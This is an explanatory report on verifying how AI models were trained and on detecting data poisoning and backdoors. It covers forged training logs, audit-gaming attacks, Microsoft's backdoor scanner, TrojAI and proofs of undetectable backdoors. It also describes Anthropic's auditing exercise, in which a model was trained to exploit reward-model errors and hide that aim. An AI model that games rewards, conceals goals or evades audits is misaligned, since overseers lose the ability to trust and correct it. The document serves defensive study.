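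All of this depends on the hardware, and researchers broke several versions of it in 2025. The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks placed a small device between a server's memory and its circuit board, and worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. In October, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), the device records encrypted memory traffic, and the attacker builds a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their contents.

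The researchers could recover the secret keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can run any program on an unprotected machine and still present a valid attestation for the approved one. SecurityWeek quotes the team as saying that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines. The attack therefore damages integrity as well as secrecy, and customers could no longer rely on attestation to learn how a model was trained.

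AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks such as this one and that the company plans no countermeasure. Intel likewise said the work did not change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

The attack isn't easy to carry out remotely. Schneier notes that the attacker must install the device and take control of the operating system, although the procedure takes only about three minutes. Protected hardware therefore remains useful against remote intruders. It is much weaker against people who can open the server, who may work for the cloud provider that the customer was trying not to trust. *TEE.fail*, the team's page about the attack, introduces the technology as a way to reduce users' trust in servers they don't control. A customer who depends on attestation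 should find out who has physical access to the machines, or keep them in a building it controls.

### Data that nobody could otherwise use

Encryption is still worth using despite these limits, although it does not prove that the data is trustworthy. Authenticated encryption stops the many attackers who can reach a file or a network connection but not the key. It costs little, and leaving it out makes every other check less reliable, because an intruder could change the records after staff had approved them.

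Secrecy can also improve the training data. A hospital that can't legally share patient records may be able to join a federated project, which adds patients the model's training would otherwise have missed. Bell and colleagues list predictive typing among the large-scale uses of secure aggregation. The training data there is what people type on their own phones, which few users would hand over.

The same tools can measure representativeness. Suppose each of ten hospitals has 20 patients from a small ethnic group, and a diagnostic model makes errors on 12% of them. One hospital's estimate has a 95% margin of

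1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points either way, which is too wide to establish much. If the hospitals use secure aggregation to add up their errors and their patients, the combined estimate comes from 200 people and the margin falls to 4.5 points. No hospital has to disclose its own results, which removes one motive for entering false ones.

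## Proving how a model was trained and tested without showing the data

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually has to trust the developer about how it was trained. The developer can't show the training records if they belong to other hospitals' patients, and may keep the weights secret because a competitor could copy them. The hospital, as the verifier, wants evidence that is reliable even if the developer is dishonest. It may want to know that the developer trained only on the declared data, that the data had a certain make-up, or that the finished model is as accurate as the developer claims.

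Examining the finished model can't settle what data it was trained on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* notes that statistical tests can't reliably confirm or refute that a particular record was in the training data, especially for large models. Repeating the whole training run can't settle it either, because an honest repeat produces different weights. But *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short stretch of training is repeatable. A verifier who starts from the same saved weights and processes the same batches in the same order will get the same result, apart from small rounding differences. The developer therefore has to keep a record during training that someone can check later.

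### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, proposed such a record. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and notes which records the model processed between one checkpoint and the next. The log also contains signatures of those records and settings such as the step size. A verifier picks a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the results. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition that every pair of neighbouring checkpoints must meet:

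d(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here wᵢ is a checkpoint, xᵢ is the data processed after it, g is the training procedure, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the largest distance the verifier will accept.

The verifier has to allow some tolerance for rounding, and a forger can exploit this. Someone who has stolen a finished model and wants to claim they trained it could write a log of 10,000 checkpoints that lie on a straight line from random weights to the stolen ones, with a step size so small that each claimed update barely moves the weights. If neighbouring checkpoints are closer together than the tolerance ε, every pair passes. A verifier could reject this forgery for its odd step size, but better forgeries exist. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) is one of several papers on attacks. Nguyen and colleagues report that a forger can produce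 a passing log with less computation than honest training takes.

The verifier has to see the checkpoints and the records, so the method suits a trusted auditor, such as a regulator, better than a customer. The checkpoints also need a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 13 billion weights takes 26 gigabytes, and a thousand checkpoints take 26 terabytes.

### Proof-of-training-data

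In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a statistical check that avoids most of the repeated training. Liu and Sharma (2026) explain in *Training Witnesses* that the check works because a language model temporarily overfits to the text it has just processed, so it predicts that text unusually well. If the developer claims that a checkpoint came directly after a batch of discharge letters, the verifier can compare the model's loss on those letters with its loss on letters from other parts of the run. If the claim is true, the loss should be unusually low on the letters in that batch.

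This check gives good evidence that the model processed the declared records, but poor evidence that it processed nothing else. A model that trained on the discharge letters and on 250 poisoned documents would still predict the letters unusually well. Added data is the main concern in a poisoning attack, and in tests by Liu and Sharma, the check couldn't reliably detect it. They had an interest in that result because they were comparing the check with their own system, but the weakness also follows from the check's design.

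### Attesting the make-up of a dataset

A verifier may only need to know what kind of data the developer used. Distribution attestation, which Vasisht Duddu and colleagues described in 2024, lets a developer prove statistical facts about a dataset without revealing the records. The email company could use it to show that 10% of its training messages are in Portuguese. The company would first publish a commitment to the dataset and then prove that the percentage holds for the committed records.

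The proof covers the language label on each message, which can be wrong. It also covers only the dataset, so the company could commit to a balanced dataset and train on a different one. The verifier therefore needs a further proof that the finished model was trained on the committed dataset.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training provides that link. The developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the finished weights, then proves that the declared procedure turns the starting weights into the finished ones. For the spam filter with one weight per word, this means proving that hidden numbers satisfy the weight-update equation for every word and every email. A developer who followed the procedure can always produce a valid proof, while one who didn't has practically no chance of doing so. The verifier learns nothing about the data or the weights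 except that the equations hold. This is a stronger guarantee than a log provides because it covers every training step.

These proofs take a lot of computation. Liu and Sharma cite a time of just under a second per update for zkDL, a recent system, on a model with 10 million weights. If proving time rose in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 2 billion weights would need about 200 seconds per update, and 100,000 updates would take about 230 days to prove. They also cite a 2026 proposal for the most advanced models, but describe it as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

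Fine-tuning with a small LoRA add-on is easier to prove because far fewer weights change. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step, so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in under 0.2 seconds. To make the calculations easier to prove, the system uses simplified arithmetic and approximates some functions, which raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%. The system can also prove that no source supplied more than its permitted share of the training examples, which would limit what one dishonest supplier could do.

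These figures come from the system's own developers and need independent confirmation. The paper also contains long passages on Wi-Fi sensing that have little to do with its subject, which raises doubts about its reliability. The proof starts from a public pretrained model, so it doesn't cover anything the model learned before fine-tuning.

### Replaying a random sample

Replaying a few random steps takes much less computation than proving all of them. The developer must commit to the record before anyone chooses the steps, or they could train honestly only where they expect a check. In SciCheck, the developer commits to the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data) with the root of a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks segments using a random value that didn't exist when the developer committed, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

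If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier replays k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

Detecting fabrication with 95% confidence takes 29 replays if 10% of the segments are fabricated, and 299 if 1% are. Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 training runs of small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and the results roughly matched the formula. Replaying the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. The researchers also tried a monitor that compared statistics from each training step with those from the verifier's own run. It detected strong tampering but missed fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics, which only replay detected.

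The same reasoning applies when a program checks each step with a fixed probability. A step is false if the developer's actual training differed from the record, for instance because they added an undeclared batch. If the program checks each step with a probability of 1%, it misses all m false steps with a probability of 0.99^m.

| False steps | Chance of missing all of them, 1% checked | Chance of missing all of them, 5% checked |
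|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 5% | practically 0% |

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so the chance of detection depends on the number of false steps, not their share. That is a problem for detecting poison, because an attacker may need few steps. A dishonest developer who puts one poisoned document in each of 250 steps has an 8% chance of escaping a check of 1% of the steps. Packing the same documents into ten steps raises that chance to 90%. It is unclear whether the poison would work as well when concentrated this way, because Souly and colleagues scattered their 250 documents at random.

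### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma published their own system, Training Witnesses, in September 2026. A program runs alongside the training and does the following at each update:

1. It records a short fingerprint of the current weights, another of the optimizer state (the running averages that many training methods keep), and hashes of the declared batch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
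3. It calculates a random number from these entries and uses it to decide whether to check the update. The trainer can't predict the result before the entries are fixed.
4. If the update is due for a check, the program repeats it from the declared data and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and adds it to a chain in which every entry contains a hash of the one before. The signing key changes after each update, so nobody can go back and sign a different version.

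A verifier can then check the chain without repeating the training. The system registers each run at the start and treats an abandoned run as a failure, so a dishonest trainer can't keep restarting until the checks happen to miss every false step.

An ordinary hash of all the weights would be slow to compute at every update, so the system multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed vectors and hashes the results. For a row of three weights and the vector (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), changing only the first weight always changes the result. Someone tampering with the weights would have to change at least two of them to keep the result the same, for example by adding 0.8 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second, since 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 × 1. With more vectors, a hidden change has to involve more weights, so a random check is more likely to find it.

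The guarantee against such hidden changes is still limited. If the fingerprint and optimizer state both match, a checked update compares only one randomly chosen weight. Suppose a trainer alters 10% of the weights in each of 300 updates without changing the fingerprints. The guaranteed chance of detection is then only

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1)^300 ≈ 26%

Liu and Sharma searched for such changes in a model with 100 million weights, using an optimisation method with access to the vectors. The fingerprint detected every result they report, because small numerical differences remained. This is encouraging, but another attacker might find a better method.

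The tests used language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights and checked 1% of updates. On a model with 2.02 billion weights, split between two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures come from training on 100 million tokens, about 0.25% of what a model of that size would need at 20 tokens per weight. The system detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time at the rates that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning. But the tests spread the false data evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random checks.

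A verifier can check whether a particular passage was in the training data. The program hashes every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length, and the verifier searches those hashes for the ones that match the passage. A developer could use this to show that a test question, or an article from a known propaganda site, was not in the data. The search finds only exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrase. It also reveals something about private data, since anyone who already has a patient's letter could check whether the model was trained on it. The verifier also needs a copy of the finished weights, so the system offers less secrecy than a zero-knowledge proof.

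### The program on the trainer's machine

The security proof for Training Witnesses assumes that the checking program can prove cryptographically that it ran correctly. Producing that cryptographic proof would be slow, so the working version relies on a program whose code is scrambled to hide its keys, running on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that the trainer can't copy, imitate or alter the program without breaking the record. If that assumption fails, a trainer could produce a valid record of a run that never happened.

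There is little evidence for the assumption. The system has not had a professional security audit. In a small test, Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false record that would pass, and the agent failed after eight hours. A skilled attacker with more time would be a harder test. Protected hardware could shield the program from the trainer's software, but the 2025 attacks on secure enclaves worked for people with physical access to the machine, which a trainer often has.

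The program that performs the updates also has to be small, because a large one could contain undeclared training data. The verifier also has to trust the starting weights. If the run begins from a model with a backdoor, the record will be accurate, but the backdoor may still be there at the end.

### A certified model that fails in use

A customer may care more about how well a model works than about how the developer trained it. Several research teams have designed zero-knowledge proofs of accuracy or fairness, in which an auditor supplies test data and the developer proves the model's score without revealing the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a dishonest developer can pass such an audit with a bad model.

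They give the example of an insurance company that saves money by denying claims. The auditor wants to certify that its model is accurate, and the company knows the audit data in advance. The company then builds its training data like this:

1. It includes every audit record with the correct answer.
2. For each feature of each record, such as age or income, it adds two near-copies, one with a slightly higher value and one with a slightly lower value. It labels all of them "deny".
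3. It trains a decision tree on this data in the normal way. A decision tree sorts records with a series of yes-or-no questions, and the company lets it grow until every final group contains only one answer.

For 1,000 audit records with ten features each, the company adds 20,000 near-copies. The finished tree gives the right answer for every audit record, but it denies any new claim unless the claim is almost identical to an approved one in the audit data.

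Luck and colleagues tested a version of the attack designed to produce as many wrong answers as possible, using six public datasets on topics such as credit, employment and crime. One model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh samples from the same source. A similar attack on fairness audits produced models that treated men and women almost equally on the audit data but almost completely differently in use. Luck and colleagues proved mathematically that the attack works on decision trees, but have only preliminary results for neural networks.

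The cryptography worked as designed. The commitment prevented the company from swapping the model, and the proof established the model's score on those 1,000 records. The failure came from assuming that a score on known records predicts the score on new ones. A proof of honest training would not have helped, because the company trained honestly on the data it had made.

Comparing the statistics of the training data with those of the audit data may not reveal the attack either, because the company can add many copies of the audit data. With 1,000 copies and ten features, the near-copies are only 20 out of every 1,020 records, or 2%, and the averages hardly change. Luck and colleagues showed that forged datasets could pass two standard statistical tests, which weakens the case for relying on distribution attestation alone. A check for duplicates would expose this version of the attack, but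 the company could try to avoid detection by varying the copies slightly.

Duplicates can also undermine a proof of differentially private training. The privacy guarantee limits the effect of one record, so a person whose record appears ten times has much weaker protection. At ε = 1, the limit on how much that person's data can change the probability of any result rises from a factor of e, about 2.7, to e¹⁰, about 22,000. The company can add duplicates without knowing the audit data.

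Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were open to the attack if the developer was dishonest about the data. The other three didn't clearly specify when the developer would see the test data, but suggested using public datasets, which would make the attack possible. Papernot, who described the basics of model training at the National Academies workshop, co-authored this study, two of the vulnerable schemes and the original proof-of-learning paper.

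### Fixing the model before drawing the test data

The repair is to have the developer commit to the finished model before the auditor draws fresh test records at random, independently of the model and its training data. The auditor then sends the records to the developer, which proves the committed model's score on them. The developer can't tailor the model to the test, because changing the model would break the commitment. One of the nine schemes already worked this way and also required the developer to put down a deposit, which it lost if it couldn't prove the promised accuracy.

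The number of test records depends on how precise the result has to be. With n independent records, the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than δ is at most

2 × e^(−2nδ²)

For a margin of two percentage points (δ = 0.02) and 99% confidence, this has to be no more than 0.01:

n = ln(2 ÷ 0.01) ÷ (2 × 0.02²) = 5.298 ÷ 0.0008 ≈ 6,600

A margin of one point would take four times as many records. The number needed does not depend on the size of the model or its training data. The formula is cautious because it covers any error rate, so a very accurate model would usually need fewer records.

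The margin affects where the auditor sets the pass mark. Suppose the auditor wants to accept models with a true error rate of 5% or less. With a margin of two percentage points, the auditor has to accept measured rates of up to 7%, or a good model could fail by chance. A model that measures 7% might have a true rate of 9%, so the auditor can only promise customers that the true rate is at most 9%.

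The result applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If 10% of the 6,600 emails in a test are Portuguese, the same formula gives a margin of about 6.3 points for Portuguese speakers. Rare inputs are even harder to test. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one email in a million, there is less than a 1% chance that any of the 6,600 emails contains it. The test can show that the filter is accurate on ordinary mail, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the filter has a backdoor.

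Auditors also can't reuse the test data once a developer has seen it. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data for every audit, hiding the test records from the developer with secure multi-party computation, or checking the model continuously on customers' queries. All three take more resources than using a public dataset. None of them works for claims about training itself, such as differential privacy, because the developer still chooses the training data. One possible solution is for each person to sign their record with a separate key so the developer could prove there were no duplicates, but nobody has yet shown how to do this efficiently.

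### Honest training on poisoned data

Proofs of training protect a verifier from a developer who lies about the process, but, like hashes and signatures, they can't show that the data was true. If the email company trains its filter on the spammer's 500 false reports, a zero-knowledge proof of that training is still valid, and replaying every step still gives the expected result. A query would confirm that the reports were in the data, but not that they were false.

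The commitment helps after someone discovers the attack. The company can't claim it used a cleaner dataset, and investigators can identify which models were trained on the false reports. A query can also confirm that a later version of the filter was trained without them. Before the discovery, though, a poisoned model can have a valid proof of training, and if the poison is a backdoor with a rare trigger, the model can also pass a fresh accuracy test.

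## Inspecting the algorithm and the trained model

An inspector has to examine the model itself to look for a backdoor that accuracy tests and proofs of training would miss. The chance of finding it depends on how much the developer lets the inspector see.

### Levels of access

Suppose an inspector examines the email company's spam filter after the spammer's 500 false reports. If she can only send queries, she can discover that messages containing "refinance" get through only if she thinks to try that word. With the weights, she can list every word's weight and see that "refinance" counts for surprisingly little. In the training code, she can see that the company never capped the number of reports per account. The false reports themselves appear only in the training data.

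| Access | What the inspector can do | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Measure error rates; try suspected triggers | Behaviour behind a trigger nobody tries |
| Weights | Calculate which inputs change the answer most; study internal activity; fine-tune the model | Which records caused a behaviour |
| Training code | Check filters, caps and settings | Whether the developer ran this code on the declared data |
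| Training data | Screen records; compare groups; search for a passage | Effects that nobody would predict from reading the records |

Guessing is hopeless for a large language model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use a test trigger five tokens long and note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. The number of possible five-token strings is then at least

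32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

At a million queries a second, trying them all would take about a billion years.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that inspectors need more than the ability to query a model. With the weights, they can attack the model more effectively, interpret its internal activity and fine-tune it to see what behaviour emerges. With the code, documents and data, they can examine how the developer built the model and choose tests that suit its likely faults.

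### The case for openness

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design, and that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this principle to AI in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. They accept that hiding a well-built system's design can slow attackers down, because attackers must first work out how it operates. But they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, since it gives a false sense of security and keeps outsiders from finding and reporting faults.

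Hall and colleagues also want developers to publish their threat models, including the attacks their systems cannot withstand. A customer who reads that a filter's certificate covers nine dishonest accounts knows not to depend on it against a few hundred. If researchers later disprove one of the stated assumptions, everyone can see which protections relied on that assumption.

Publishing an algorithm or a trained model improves security only if competent people inspect it. The longer version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites Schneier's warning that open-source code is more secure only when people study it and developers fix faults quickly. Inspection is harder for weights than for code, because a volunteer can find a suspicious line of code by reading it but can't check a billion numbers that way. Published weights therefore need inspection tools as well as people willing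 to use them.

### The case for secrecy, and the missing key

Publishing the algorithm and the trained model helps attackers fool the model and evade its data filters. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, since a competitor who copies the weights avoids the cost of training.

The disagreement is about whether an AI system has anything like a cryptographic key, which can stay secret while everything else is open. The AES-256 algorithm is public, and its security depends on a random key that the owner can replace in seconds. A wrong guess at the key doesn't reveal how close it was.

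A model's weights lack these properties. Replacing them means training again, and every answer the model gives reveals something about them. A secret setting is no better. Suppose the email company publishes its weights but hides the score above which it blocks a message. The spammer can calculate any message's score, so he sends himself one that scores 0.5. If it arrives, the cutoff is higher and he tries 0.75. Each message halves the remaining range, so after ten he knows the cutoff to within

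1 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Some secrets around an AI system work like keys, in that an organisation can replace them after use and knowing an old one doesn't help anyone predict the next. Examples are signing keys, test records that the developer hasn't seen, and the random numbers that decide which training steps a verifier will replay. There is therefore a strong case for publishing the procedures that use these secrets, such as signing, testing and spot checks. The case is weaker for weights and filter rules, because publishing them gives attackers a lasting advantage, but a company should still assume that an insider will eventually leak them.

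### Vetted inspectors

Structured access is a middle position in which the developer gives selected inspectors more access than the public gets. An inspector might run calculations on the weights through an interface that prevents copying, or work on the developer's premises under a nondisclosure agreement. Casper and colleagues argue that such technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the security risks of a deeper audit small.

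According to Hall and colleagues, security researchers widely favour disclosing faults in stages, telling the developer first and the public later, once there has been time for a repair. An AI inspector could do the same with a newly found trigger, because publishing it immediately would let anyone use it.

This arrangement loses much of the benefit of inspection by many independent people. Customers also have to trust the inspector, who may depend on the developer for payment and future access. Customers should at least be able to check that the inspector examined the model they are using, by comparing its hash with the one in the inspector's signed report.

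### Anthropic's auditing exercise

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) reports an experiment in which inspectors had different levels of access. The researchers trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models make 52 errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.

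The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores. The researchers trained it to conceal that aim too. Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model.

The three teams that had the weights and a representative sample of the training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send queries, did not. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the exercise, describes access to training data as crucial. But the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

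The other teams' methods do suggest that the data mattered, because each team found the few training documents that described the errors. A researcher on the fastest team did this in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into "features" that people can often interpret. In a later test, an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same search phrase, worked just as well.

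Interpretability helped more when the researchers asked why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the data for similar text returned only recipes. Using the sparse autoencoder, they found that features connected with reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe. They switched those features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

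The exercise was easier than most real investigations because the training data contained a written explanation of the fault. Phantom Transfer data contains no such explanation, though auditors sometimes detected models trained on it just by asking the models about their preferences. However, concealment training may have made the model in the exercise harder to question than one in a real investigation. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that four teams are too few for a reliable comparison.

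Such a test is hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors vary in skill and can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model and its data so that others can at least compare inspection tools on the same case.

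### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a scanner for models whose weights are available. It takes advantage of the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. In the models they examined, the memorised text included many of the poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
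2. It groups similar outputs and picks out strings of characters that keep recurring, since one of them may be the trigger.
3. It places each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measures the effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious strings. If one of them changes the model's answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

Step 3 combines three signs of a backdoor into a score for each candidate x, and a lower score is more suspicious:

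L(x) = average over the questions of [γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D]

The term A measures how strongly the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. A tends to be low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. If ten next words are equally likely, the entropy is about 3.3 bits, but if one word has a probability of 99% and another 1%, it is only 0.08 bits. D is low when the model's normal answer has become unlikely. γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign.

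The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The trigger made 41 of the models produce a fixed hostile message and the other six write insecure code.

| Model family | Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | Fixed message | 5 of 6 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed message | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed message | 12 of 12 |
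| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed message | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed message | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models | Fixed message | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-message backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small number. The true rate of false alarms could be as high as

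1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

at 95% confidence. A site that scanned 10,000 clean models would have about 2,100 false alarms at that rate, and 100 even at a rate of 1%.

Detection is easier because a scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

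They say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. This is true of the search, but step 4 used one measure for fixed messages and another for insecure code, so someone looking for a different kind of harm would have to design a suitable measure. The experiments also covered only backdoors planted during fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the scanner would find one planted during pretraining.

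The scanner did better than two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, though the comparison with BAIT is hard to interpret. Bullwinkel and colleagues give BAIT's detection rate on 12 Phi-4-mini models as 92.3%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. It also warns that the scanner can miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and that nobody has tested it on models that handle images or sound.

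### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can also be a subject or situation rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a book title, wouldn't have activated it. The experiment tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner but not the scanner itself, which uses a special opening marker and many different settings. Still, the result shows that a model may not repeat its poisoned data often enough for a search to work.

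Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with simple backdoors made for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings. An inspector would usually start with less information, because she wouldn't know the harmful action.

Results are better when the trigger is an exact string. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning appears to have changed the model's response to them, using honestly trained models for comparison. In 12 cases where an attacker had pushed the signal deeper into the network, one version of the method ranked the trigger first in eight, and an improved version ranked it first in all 12. In 11 of the 23 trigger designs, the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, a far larger share than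 in the 250-document experiment. The method also needs comparison models, which an inspector may not have.

### Detection rates in TrojAI

The largest programme of tests was TrojAI, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The collections included image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors.

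*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes two main approaches to detecting backdoored models. In weight analysis, a detector looks for statistical patterns in the weights that distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. This method is fast and works well on small models when the inspector has similar models for comparison. In trigger inversion, a program searches for an input change that makes the model behave as the attacker intended. This method takes much more computation but was probably more successful, especially as the models grew.

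The main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In a 2024 round on language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams scored 1. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about 0.5.

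A less reliable backdoor can still be dangerous. If it works 20% of the time and the attacker can try it 20 times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

Weak backdoors aren't always harder to find, though. In an earlier round on question-answering models, they lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

A detector that scored well on image models often failed on language models, and teams had to do substantial work for each new type of model. Many detectors were sensitive to details such as the step size and the number of passes through the data. A developer who buys a detector should therefore test it on models similar to the developer's own, including some with backdoors planted for the test. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. TrojAI didn't test language models with more than about seven billion weights,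 so its scores are weak evidence of how well detectors would work on the largest systems now in use.

### Weaknesses without an attacker

TrojAI's detectors sometimes flagged models that nobody had attacked. Some of these detections were caused by real faults in the models, which the report calls "natural Trojans". For example, an image model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows. An attacker could then use grass much like a planted trigger.

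Inspection can reveal faults like these, which come from unrepresentative training data. A few photographs of cows on beaches might have prevented the cow fault, but no check for tampering would have revealed it. An inspector who finds such a shortcut in the finished model can't always tell whether an attacker put it there. The customer needs it repaired in either case, but its origin matters to anyone deciding whether to investigate a supplier.

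A reconstructed trigger isn't always recognisable. In a 2024 competition, researchers recovered planted triggers from an image model and asked 100 people to identify each one from eight options. When the triggers were recovered with a method from the TrojAI programme, 92% of people recognised a clownfish but only 5% recognised wood grain, fewer than would be expected from guessing. An inspector might therefore have strong evidence that a model responds to something without being able to identify what the model is responding to.

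### Reading a model's internal activity

Once somebody knows the trigger, its effect inside the model can be easy to detect. TrojAI researchers built linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a backdoor is active. They based each probe on the difference between the model's average activations for inputs that triggered the backdoor and for inputs that didn't. In 40 language models, the best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935.

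The average was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, but fell to 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The probes also needed examples containing the trigger, so they are more useful for monitoring a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Sparse autoencoder features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. But those features didn't necessarily control the switch, and removing other features suppressed it. An inspector who disables the features that best detect the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

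### Backdoors that no inspector can detect

Better tools can't solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. "Undetectable" here means that for every test T an inspector could run in a reasonable time,

|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags a clean model)| ≤ δ

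where δ shrinks rapidly towards zero as the attacker's secret key gets longer. Even the best test then does almost no better than guessing.

The proof has two parts, which cover different models and levels of access. One part shows that if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that an inspector who can only query it can't find a single input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. This part doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who examines the weights.

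The other part covers inspectors who have all the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model. The first, random Fourier feature models, transform each input with randomly chosen waves and then fit a simple classifier. The second, random ReLU networks, have a single hidden layer with random weights. The proof assumes that no computer can solve two statistical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, in a reasonable time.

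Both parts concern an attacker who carries out the training, such as a dishonest supplier, and who holds a true cryptographic key that an ordinary user of the model lacks. They rule out a general promise that careful enough inspection will find every backdoor. They don't show that someone who adds 250 documents to a dataset can make an undetectable backdoor, or that anyone can hide a backdoor in a modern language model from a full inspection.

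### Removal without detection

A customer may not need to find a backdoor to get rid of it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this is possible when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct price of x items is 3x, and a model gives the right price for every number except 17. A customer who wants the price of 17 items picks a random number, such as 5, and asks about 22 and 5 instead:

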